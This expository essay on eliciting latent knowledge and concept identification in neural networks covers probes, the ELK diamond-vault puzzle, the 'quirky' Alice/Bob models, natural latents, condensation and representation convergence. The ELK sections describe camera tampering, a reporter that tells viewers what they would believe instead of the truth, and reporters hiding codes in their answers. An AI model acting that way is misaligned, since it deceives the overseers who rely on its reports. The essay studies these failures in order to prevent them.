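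Newer results are mixed. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimate a language learner's proficiency from a model's activations. Their performance fell by 37.9 per cent on texts from outside the training collections, apparently because they relied on each text's language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for monitoring Google's models had trouble with long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

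Grammar is an encouraging exception. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually work on others, though accuracy was on average 14 per cent higher on the kind of error they were trained on. This gap was about 7 per cent when the probes used activations near the end of the sentence.

One possible explanation is that a language model uses grammar to predict nearly every word, so training pushes it to represent grammar in a single general way. An estimate of the writer's proficiency is much less useful for prediction. If this is right, probes for diamond should work better in a system trained to predict the results of physical tests than in one trained only on videos of jewellery.

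Even when a probe transfers to a new task, it can be unclear what the probe detects. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text, then applied to true and false statements. It transferred better when it used a summary of how a layer transforms its input than when it used the activations themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that the method captures what the model does when it outputs a true statement. But true statements are usually plausible, so the probe may still be detecting plausibility.

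### What a label reveals

Varied examples can keep a probe from picking up shops, languages and topics along with the concept, but they don't remove the limit Wentworth describes in *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that people care about latent variables in their own world models, whereas their labels and choices reveal only their estimates of those variables.

Let $Z$ be 1 if a stone is diamond and 0 if it isn't, and let $O$ be everything the person has seen of it. She cares about $Z$. Her label depends on

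$$P_{\text{person}}(Z = 1 \mid O)$$

which is how probable she thinks it is that the stone is diamond. If a fake looks perfect, this can be close to 1 while $Z$ is 0.

Wentworth gives an example in which an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a distant country, but people notice it only when the pictures happen to include a news report about mass graves. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures wouldn't fix this, because they can't foresee all the effects of a complicated action.

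Learning from people's behavior has the same weakness. A buyer who wants a real diamond and a buyer who only wants the look of one will make the same purchases if neither can detect a fake. The first buyer can say that she wants a real one, but then the system has to work out what "real diamond" refers to, which is what it was trying to learn from her.

Some things people care about may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts that person's model of the world will make bad predictions, and one that uses a better model may find nothing in it that corresponds to a ghost. Diamond is an easier case. Wentworth points out that examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. The same is surely true of diamonds, and there are theorems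 about when two learners must share a variable that captures such a pattern.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, agreed with the diagnosis but doubted that the solution should be a general rule for matching one model to another. People often revise their concepts when they learn they were wrong about the world. He thought an AI should learn how people would endorse making these revisions, rather than simply replace their beliefs with its own. If the AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, its owner may reasonably not want it to act on that belief. Wentworth found this argument persuasive.

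### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the difficulty into a precise puzzle. An AI runs a high-security vault that holds a diamond, with a camera on the diamond and many devices for stopping thieves. Part of the AI is a predictor. It takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

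Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some may lead to a perfect video because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has swapped it for a fake or put a false picture in front of the lens. To predict the video correctly when there has been tampering, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. So the developers add another output to the network, called the reporter, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A linear probe for diamond is a very simple reporter.

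The developers train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence. They want a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in the room, the direct translator goes through the points until it finds the diamond. But training may produce a human simulator instead, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. If $s$ is the predictor's state, $v(s)$ the video it predicts and $a$ the actions, the two reporters compute

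$$R_{\text{direct}}(s) = T(s), \qquad R_{\text{human}}(s) = B\big(v(s), a\big)$$

where $T$ is the translation and $B$ is the belief that a person forms from the video and the actions.

| What happens | A person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

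The labels are values of $B$, since a person produced each one by watching a video. Whenever people judge correctly, $T(s)$ and $B(v(s),a)$ are equal, and both reporters have zero loss. More labels of this kind can't distinguish the two reporters, just as more clips from shops can't distinguish "diamond" from the shop rule. If people label a few fakes "yes", the human simulator has the lower loss, which is the danger Wentworth saw in rewarding a robot for fakes.

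A model trained on huge amounts of human writing probably represents both what a stone is and what people would think it is. A linear probe could pick up either. The probe is too simple to work out a person's beliefs from a video by itself, but it can use what the network has already computed.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues consider getting a different kind of label by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other viewers, and then label the result herself. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while a viewer checks three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer would then contradict the operator's label, so training could correct it.

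A more thorough human simulator, however, could check all hundred weaknesses, as a very patient person might, and so agree with the operator every time. It would miss the tampering only when the AI used something that no human knows, such as an odd fact about transistors. The direct translator would still report the tampering in such cases, but the training data contain none of them.

People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world before they label anything. Christiano and colleagues find that even honest assistants could leave a gap between what a network can predict and what people can understand, because training a network to predict well may be much easier than producing an explanation that people can follow. A network might predict how proteins fold long before anyone can say why they fold that way. The last proposal is to have people adopt whatever model of the world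 predicts best, but that model may contain nothing that they would recognise as a diamond.

Planting stones of known composition among the examples still seems well worth doing for ordinary fakes. It rules out the simplest human simulators, which are probably the ones current systems are most likely to learn.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If we can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, we may be able to do so by how they compute those answers. A regulariser adds a penalty to the training loss that depends on this computation. Because both reporters fit the labels equally well, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

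Christiano and colleagues began by penalising complexity. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human term in the predictor's variables. But the translation grows with the predictor while the human model stays the same size, so the translator eventually becomes the more complex of the two. If the predictor works with fields and particles, for example, the translator must define atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can define a diamond in a room.

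Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, though they found it more promising. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to reason from the video. But the penalty favours the direct translator only if the training cases are hard to reason about. When people can see at a glance what happened, simulating them may take little computation.

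Another idea is to penalize a reporter more for relying on results that the predictor computes later. The predictor has to determine whether a thief takes the diamond before it can determine what the camera shows afterwards, so a reporter that waits for the final video is suspect. This can fail if a thief first hacks the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the hack has worked, the viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet determined. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will think so, and it will then miss this theft.

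A human simulator needs only the video from the predictor, so it would work with almost any predictor, whereas a translator fits only one. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors, but a human simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the predictor it was trained with and outputting nonsense for any other. This check adds little complexity if the predictor is easy to describe, as a simulation with a few physical laws and an enormous number of atoms would be.

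The report's last proposal is to compare answers across similar situations. If tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in a nearly identical one, a human simulator will give suspiciously different answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could easily learn to keep its answers consistent, but said their argument for this was far from conclusive.

They then invited other people to try. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, mostly for ideas like these:

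| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Only honest answers differ when two videos are the same | The reporter can treat the state as a random number and vary its answers arbitrarily |
| Reward answers that help another AI | Facts are more useful than a viewer's guesses | The reporter can hide a code in answers that nobody can check |
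| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A viewer's belief can flip when the world has hardly changed | The predictor's state can also jump, for example if it stores facts as sentences and adds a "not" |
| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | Finding the diamond may take fewer than reading the video | Working out what the viewer will believe may take fewer still |
| Compress the predictor's state first | This may remove what is needed to predict the viewer | The shortest summary may be a description of what the viewer would believe |

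In one example of a sudden change, a thief raises a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later attempt. The sixth attempt takes 1/32 of a second, so it can fit between two frames of a camera that records 30 frames a second. The human simulator reports a theft five times and then a safe diamond, even though the sixth theft is almost the same as the fifth.

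All these failures are possible, but they are not predictions. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if it fails for any predictor they can plausibly imagine, because they want one that keeps working however capable AI becomes. A penalty that fails this test might still work on the networks people build, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### From easy questions to hard ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports the experiment closest to the vault. Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions.

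On Alice's hard questions, the probes did only slightly worse than probes that had also been trained on hard examples. The more important test used Bob's hard questions, where the model's own answers were wrong, and the probes could still recover the right answer to a significant extent. The models had apparently kept a representation of the truth that didn't depend on who was in the prompt, and the probes detected it even though their training data included no cases in which the truth and the output differed.

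This supports the simple strategy of training on easy cases and hoping that the probe generalizes. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would also have fitted Alice's questions perfectly, but would have failed on Bob's.

Bob's case differs from the vault in two ways. Bob's mistakes came from a short period of fine-tuning on a model that had already learned the correct answers, so the truth may have been unusually easy to find. Bob's answers also followed an artificial rule, whereas the rival to the truth in the vault is what an intelligent person would believe, which a language model has learned about from nearly all of its training text. Wen and colleagues' test of surprising truths is less reassuring on this second point, because some saved copies of the same model followed what was true and others followed what only sounded true. A better test for diamonds would train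 probes on stones that people label correctly, then try the probes on fakes that fool people but that the model can identify from other evidence, such as a density test.

### Repeating the step

If a reporter can generalize from easy cases to slightly harder ones, its answers on the harder cases could serve as labels for another round of training. Some argue that no automatic method for doing this can be guaranteed safe, or at least that it would be very strange if one could.

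The argument imagines a method that takes a predictor and a set of cases that people can judge, and produces a reporter with two properties. The reporter never answers "yes, the diamond is there" when it isn't, although it may miss some diamonds. And it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set. Let $E_0$ be the original set and $B_n$ the cases in which the reporter from round $n$ answers "yes". Then

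$$E_{n+1} = E_n \cup B_n$$

Every positive prediction is correct, so each larger set is as trustworthy as the one before. If a suitable predictor is available at every step, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

By then the method would also have covered cases for which people would have to extend their concepts. Suppose an operation turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, atom by atom. All its organs look normal, but its body can't use any food on Earth, and it starves. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have called the dog healthy. Doing the same to a diamond hardly matters, because the mirror image of diamond's lattice is the same lattice. Treating the two cases differently seems to require knowledge of what people value in dogs and in diamonds, but the labels contained only plain facts about easy cases, so it is unclear where that knowledge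 would come from.

The proponents of this argument don't claim a proof, and they admit they haven't shown that the process would reach its end. Even if every round adds something, the process could fall short, because each round could add half as much as the last. The guarantee also has to be perfect. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of letting in a wrong "yes", the chance of at least one after a hundred rounds would be about 63 per cent.

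Critics objected mainly to the jump from clear questions to unclear ones. The argument starts with cases where "Is the diamond in the vault?" has a definite answer, and ends with cases where it may not have one. It assumes that a suitable predictor exists for the unclear cases too, and such a strong assumption can easily lead to strange conclusions. The process might also settle on a smaller set, such as everything that follows logically from the labelled cases.

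Another reply was that a reporter doesn't need a definite answer for every case. It could output "ambiguous" for a diamond that someone has taken apart and rebuilt, and the AI could choose a plan that leaves the stone on its pedestal. The argument's defenders answer that recognising when a concept no longer clearly applies already takes some knowledge of what people want from it. That seems right for the mirrored dog, but it is much less of a problem for the vault, where a reporter could answer "ambiguous" far too often and still be useful, provided it never answered "yes" for a fake.

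## Conditions under which two learners share a concept

People can find a concept inside a network only if the network contains something that corresponds to it. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives reason to expect that it often will. According to the hypothesis, the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, and many kinds of mind will end up using roughly the same ones. If so, a person and an AI that had both learned a lot about minerals would both have something like the concept of diamond, even if they worked in completely different ways.

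Quine's rabbit example is a reason to doubt that two learners share a concept, because they can fit the same observations and still divide up the world differently. Two mathematical theories from 2025 are attempts to identify when this can't happen.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two batches of coin flips or two pieces of a stone. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable $\Lambda_A$ and Bob with $\Lambda_B$, and the two variables may look nothing alike. Alice wants to be sure that $\Lambda_A$ is a function of $\Lambda_B$, so that anyone who knew $\Lambda_B$ could work out $\Lambda_A$.

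Both latents have to explain everything the two observations have in common. This condition is called mediation, and it means that someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about $X_2$ by looking at $X_1$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Another condition, redundancy, is that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

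Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer in any small region gives the temperature of the whole. Distant regions share almost no other information, because collisions between molecules scramble it.

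The main theorem is that Alice can be sure her mediating latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Redundancy is enough to make Alice's latent a function of Bob's. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, by mediation. But Alice can work out her latent from either one alone, and she gets the same answer both ways. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so once we know Bob's latent, Alice's has just one possible value.

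Redundancy and mediation are both necessary. Bob may use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. If Alice's latent is to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of that too, and these two requirements are exactly redundancy. Her latent must also mediate, because otherwise she could satisfy the guarantee with a constant, which is a function of everything and explains nothing.

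The theorem still works if the conditions hold only approximately. In that case

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \;\le\; I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once we know Bob's. The term $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)$ is the information the observations still share once we know Bob's latent, so it measures how far his latent is from mediating between them. The last two terms measure how far Alice's latent is from being redundant.

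It follows that any mediating latent contains at least the information in the natural latent, and any redundant one contains at most that. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates this with a long list of numbers from 1 to 6. Alice thinks of them as rolls of a biased die, and Bob predicts them equally well with a large neural network that nobody understands. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. Activations that she can estimate from either batch alone can't contain more than the bias, but they may contain less, such as only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations that meet both conditions are equivalent to the bias.

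### How much noise is too much

Suppose two gemmologists test the same stone, and half of all the stones they see are diamonds. Each gives the wrong verdict with probability $p$, independently of the other. Take $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be their verdicts and Alice's latent to be whether the stone is diamond. This latent mediates perfectly, since the errors are independent. Its redundancy error is

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

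If the gemmologists are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the error is 0.08 bits, and the theorem guarantees that any mediating latent of Bob's leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the stone is diamond. If they are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the error is 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.94 bits. That bound is nearly useless, because the answer carries only one bit of information.

The redundancy error is much smaller when each observation contains more evidence. If each gemmologist runs five independent tests that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ each contain all five results, the error drops from 0.47 to 0.04 bits. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating a thousand rolls of a die as two observations of 500 rolls instead of a thousand separate ones.

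They also work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The more common side will nearly always be the same in both batches, unless the coin is very close to fair. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

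The gemmologists' errors also have to be independent. If the same fakes fool both of them, and they otherwise make no mistakes, their verdicts always match. The natural latent is then "passes for diamond with these two", because either verdict alone reveals it and it completely explains why they agree. Whether the stone really is diamond is not a natural latent, because neither verdict reliably reveals it and it doesn't fully explain their agreement. So two learners who know only these verdicts are guaranteed to share the wrong concept, which is the one Wentworth worried a robot would learn from being rewarded for fakes.

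### Two pieces of one diamond

We can apply the theorem to diamond by letting $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the exact arrangements of atoms in two small pieces at opposite ends of one unbroken crystal. We can tell from either piece alone whether the material is diamond, so "diamond" satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, though, because the pieces have more in common than their material. The rows of atoms point the same way throughout a single crystal, so someone who knows that the stone is diamond can still predict the orientation of one piece from the other. The pieces probably also contain similar amounts of nitrogen, a common impurity.

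The natural latent for these two pieces is therefore something like "diamond with this orientation and about this much nitrogen", which is much more specific than the human concept and closer to a description of one particular stone.

"Diamond" is still a function of this natural latent, and the proof that redundancy is enough doesn't require Alice's latent to mediate. So any latent of Bob's that mediates between the two pieces determines whether the stone is diamond. But it also determines the orientation and the nitrogen content, and the theorem doesn't single out the material as the part people have a word for.

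The result also depends on what the learners observe. Suppose they know only whether a stone sinks in methylene iodide and whether its facet edges look double under a magnifier. Either test can distinguish moissanite from the other two materials, but neither can distinguish diamond from cubic zirconia. If these are the only three materials, the natural latent for the two tests is whether the stone is moissanite, and Bob could predict both results perfectly without a concept of diamond. If the two observations are instead photographs in which all three materials look the same, the material fails the redundancy condition completely, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

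### Different stones

Orientation and impurities should matter less if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are different stones. Suppose a dealer sells sealed parcels, each containing either only diamonds or only moissanites, and the learners examine two stones from one parcel. The stones lie at random angles and come from different places, so their material is all they have in common. Either stone is enough to identify the material, so the natural latent is exactly whether the stones are diamond. But if the whole parcel came from one mine, the latent might include the nitrogen content again.

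People rarely encounter diamonds grouped this way. If the learners already know everything about minerals and pick two stones independently, they learn nothing about one stone from the other. Any constant is then a natural latent, and the learners have no interesting concept to share.

Learners who don't yet know about minerals are in a better position. Suppose each of two observations is a large collection of stones. Either collection would show that clear stones come in several kinds, and how dense, hard and common each kind is. Once the learners know these facts, they can learn nothing more about one collection from the other. The natural latent is therefore a description of the kinds, just as the bias is the natural latent for a thousand rolls of a die. This description includes what diamonds are like, but not whether the stone on the table is a diamond.

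A learner needs to know what each kind of stone is like and which kind a given stone belongs to, so the ordinary concept of diamond seems to involve at least two latents, one for each. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts the same for everyday concepts such as cars and trees, and describes natural latents as a low-level tool for building something richer. It mentions an attempt to handle a simple clustering model with two sets of latents, where each set is natural once the other is known. A theorem about concepts of this kind would be much closer to what a developer needs.

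### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many latents at once. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions together, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched. If questions about fluids and questions about animal populations both need differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a notebook tagged for both. Otherwise the clerk must fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both subjects.

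In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and the notebooks are latents. Let $L_S$ be the latent tagged for the set of variables $S$. It must be possible to rebuild each variable exactly from the latents tagged for it. The cost of a question about a set of variables $A$ is

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{S \cap A \neq \emptyset} H(L_S \mid \text{latents tagged for more than } S) \;\ge\; H(X_A)$$

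The latents "tagged for more than $S$" are those whose tags include all of $S$ and something else. The clerk always fetches them along with $L_S$, so $L_S$ needn't repeat what they contain. Under any arrangement, the clerk must fetch at least $H(X_A)$, the information in the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every $A$.

A small invented example illustrates this for diamond. Suppose we have two pieces from each of two stones in one of the dealer's parcels, with $X_1$ and $X_2$ from one stone and $X_3$ and $X_4$ from the other. The material takes one bit to describe, each stone's orientation takes three, and each piece has two bits of detail found nowhere else. The table compares three ways of storing this information.

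| Pieces asked about | One notebook per piece | Everything in one notebook | Shared facts stored once | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 6 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ (same stone) | 12 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| $X_1$ and $X_3$ (different stones) | 12 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| All four | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The perfect arrangement puts the material in a notebook tagged for all four pieces, each stone's orientation in a notebook tagged for that stone, and the remaining details in notebooks tagged for single pieces. A natural latent for $X_1$ and $X_2$ would combine the material and the orientation, but condensation separates them because the other stone shares only the material.

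Eisenstat's main result, sometimes called the objectivity theorem, applies to two learners with perfect condensations of the same variables. For each set $S$, either learner can use all their own latents tagged for at least everything in $S$ to compute all of the other's. No notebook has more tags than the one for all four pieces, so in the example Alice and Bob must both have the material there. They may still record a stone's orientation differently. Bob might number the possible orientations one way for diamond and another way for moissanite, but Alice can translate his numbers once she knows the material. An approximate version of the theorem covers condensations that come close to the minimum.

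Natural latents are a simple case of this theory. If several variables have a natural latent, we can tag it for all of them and store what is left of each variable separately, and the result is a condensation. *Condensation* reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to describe what minds can have in common without assuming one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out, though, that the mathematics so far does pick out a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, whenever its conditions hold.

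Those conditions can fail even in very small cases. If two fair coins are flipped and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, so no notebook should have tags for two of them. That leaves three separate notebooks of one bit each. But any two of the variables determine the third, so all three together contain only two bits. Answering a question about all three therefore requires reading three bits instead of the minimum of two, so no perfect condensation exists.

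Demski also considers the rule for fetching notebooks artificial, although the results depend on it. Visitors must be able to ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. In *condensation and relevance* (2026), he says the benefit of organising information this way is that typical questions can be answered from small parts of it. A mind plausibly needs this, among other things, but it also has to work out the answers, and the theory doesn't count the effort of the clerk's thinking.

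### Translations that nobody can carry out

Both theories measure information but not the computation needed to extract it. Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of prime numbers and Bob's is their product. Each determines the other, so the latents are equivalent under both theories. But if the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a network's internal state could determine whether a stone is diamond even if nobody can extract the answer.

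The guarantee can mean very little, because Bob is free to use $X_1$ as his latent. His "concept" could then be a complete list of the atoms in one piece of the stone. Alice's concept of diamond is a function of that list, but the list itself is only raw material from which someone might work out a concept of diamond. The designers who wanted AIXI to make diamonds already had this problem.

If a vault's predictor satisfies the theorem's conditions, a reporter can easily translate the predictor's state directly, but training could still produce a reporter that instead outputs what a human viewer would believe.

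Real networks may also lack the right latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems to represent natural latents when they have to predict one part of the world from another and can pass only limited information between the stages of the calculation. If a network predicts $X_2$ from $X_1$ as well as possible, and all the information it uses passes through one layer, then that layer's activations mediate between the two. Any natural latent must therefore be a function of those activations. But the layer may also contain a lot of other information, and the function may be too complicated for a linear probe to recover. The result is more informative when the limit on information is tighter.

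The requirement that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions is also demanding. Small errors in mediation and redundancy do limited harm, but the theorem can fail when Alice and Bob disagree slightly about the observations. A capable AI would presumably predict most things somewhat better than people do, so a version of the theorem that tolerates such differences would be more useful. People could then expect an approximate match wherever the AI's predictions were only slightly better than theirs. Other research looks for identifiability theorems, which give conditions under which the data and some assumptions allow only one set of latent variables.

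### The evidence for convergence

The mathematics shows when learners must share information, but whether they share concepts is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell think learners usually do. They point out that babies learn words from a few examples, so babies must do nearly all the work of picking out possible meanings before they hear the word. They also mention that researchers find human-like concepts in neural networks and can sometimes graft parts of one network into another. The argument about babies is good evidence about people, who have similar brains and lives, but weaker evidence about machines.

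The best-known claim about machines is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as networks get larger and learn from more data, their internal representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from pictures.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture $i$, they found the set $\mathcal N^{\text{image}}(i)$ of the ten pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same with the captions and a language model to get $\mathcal N^{\text{text}}(i)$, and measured the overlap:

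$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal N^{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal N^{\text{text}}(i)|}{10}$$

The average overlap was larger for more capable language models, even though they had learned only from text. The models seemed to be learning the same structure of the world in different ways.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures. The average overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 with the original 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the two models' lists of ten had less than one tenth of an item in common on average. The overlap between two models of the same type stayed stable, so the larger collection didn't make all agreement impossible.

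Koepke and colleagues explain this with a picture of a car. When the collection is small, the nearest neighbours in both models are simply other cars. With millions of pictures, the vision model finds cars photographed in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both sets of neighbours are reasonable, but they don't match. If each set instead contains the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap stays about the same as the collection grows. The models therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Neither more detailed captions nor stronger language models closed the gap, and the original upward trend levelled off when they added newer models.

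Agreement between two models about broad categories is no evidence that they agree on what counts as diamond. A vision model and a language model could both place diamond rings among jewellery, yet the vision model would group a moissanite ring with the diamonds, while the language model might group the ring's caption with other texts about silicon carbide.

Some of the earlier evidence also came from the way researchers measured similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two problems. Suppose two networks describe the same $n$ pictures with lists of $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers, and the descriptions have nothing to do with each other. If the numbers are independent and have variance 1, the squared covariances between the two lists still add up, on average, to

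$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

so wide networks can look similar by accident. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances to find a good match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairings between the two sets of inputs, each time searching again for the best layers and recalculating the similarity. They counted only the similarity above what shuffling usually produced. On measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared. The networks still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The researchers proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near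 each other.

Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that even this is too generous. With only about a thousand items, an item's ten nearest neighbours mostly share a broad category with it, so the surviving "local" agreement may only be agreement about broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of local and global agreement differ in more than scale, since some compare which items are neighbours and others compare distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats what two models share as the full set of comparison criteria that both satisfy. This seems right, because a developer who wants two networks to share a concept of diamond needs them to classify the same stones as diamond, including unusual ones, but doesn't need them to agree on every distance.

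Similar designs can also produce similar representations. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. A network's width can inflate this measure, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the comparison shows that a high score needn't come from learning about the world. The trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems they failed to solve.

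Nearly all this work compares models of still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the effects of actions, the kind a diamond-making agent would depend on.

### What the data have in common

The natural abstraction hypothesis could explain the agreement that remains after these corrections, but so could the way training data is selected. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models from what people chose to write, so both kinds of data are already organised around the objects that matter to people. Two networks could therefore both learn the category "car" because people photograph and discuss cars, even if a mind with other interests would divide up the same scenes differently.

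Training on more varied data, such as medical scans and satellite pictures, would probably reduce these human biases, but people also designed those instruments and decided where to point them. The theorem doesn't rule out such biases either, because it applies only after Alice and Bob have agreed on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Two pieces of one crystal and two stones from a parcel gave different natural latents, and physics doesn't determine which pair to compare.

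A fair test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would need networks trained on data that people did little to select, such as raw sensor readings from robots that chose their own experiments. If those networks also learned human categories, the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

The explanation may not matter much for a system trained mostly on human writing and pictures, since it will probably have a concept close to our "diamond" either way. It would matter for a system that learned mainly from its own experiments on carbon. That system might group diamond with lonsdaleite because both are hard, or separate diamonds by nitrogen content because nitrogen affects how well they conduct heat.

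## Training methods that shape the representation

To make a network more likely to learn a concept like ours, developers could try to train it to represent each property of a scene with a separate variable. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, and for some years many of them hoped to get one without labels. They assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, its colour and the direction of the light, produce each picture, and that a network trained in the right way would separate them.

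### Why unlabelled pictures are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data without further assumptions. Two factors are enough to show the problem. Let $z_1$ be a stone's hardness and $z_2$ its colour, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows the standard bell curve. Their joint density is

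$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the point (0, 0), so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

Like $z_1$ and $z_2$, the variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, and each follows the standard bell curve. A learner that uses $u_1$ and $u_2$ can convert them back to hardness and colour, so it can generate the same pictures with the same frequencies as a learner that uses $z_1$ and $z_2$. But both of its variables mix hardness with colour, and no number of unlabelled pictures can distinguish the two learners.

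The same method works for other continuous distributions. The proof stretches each factor until it follows the bell curve, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching. This gives infinitely many sets of variables that fit the data, each mixing every factor with every other.

The learner with the mixed variables still has all the information, since hardness is $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. Under the theorem about natural latents, the two descriptions would count as the same latent. But someone who turns up one of the learner's variables to get a harder stone will also change the colour.

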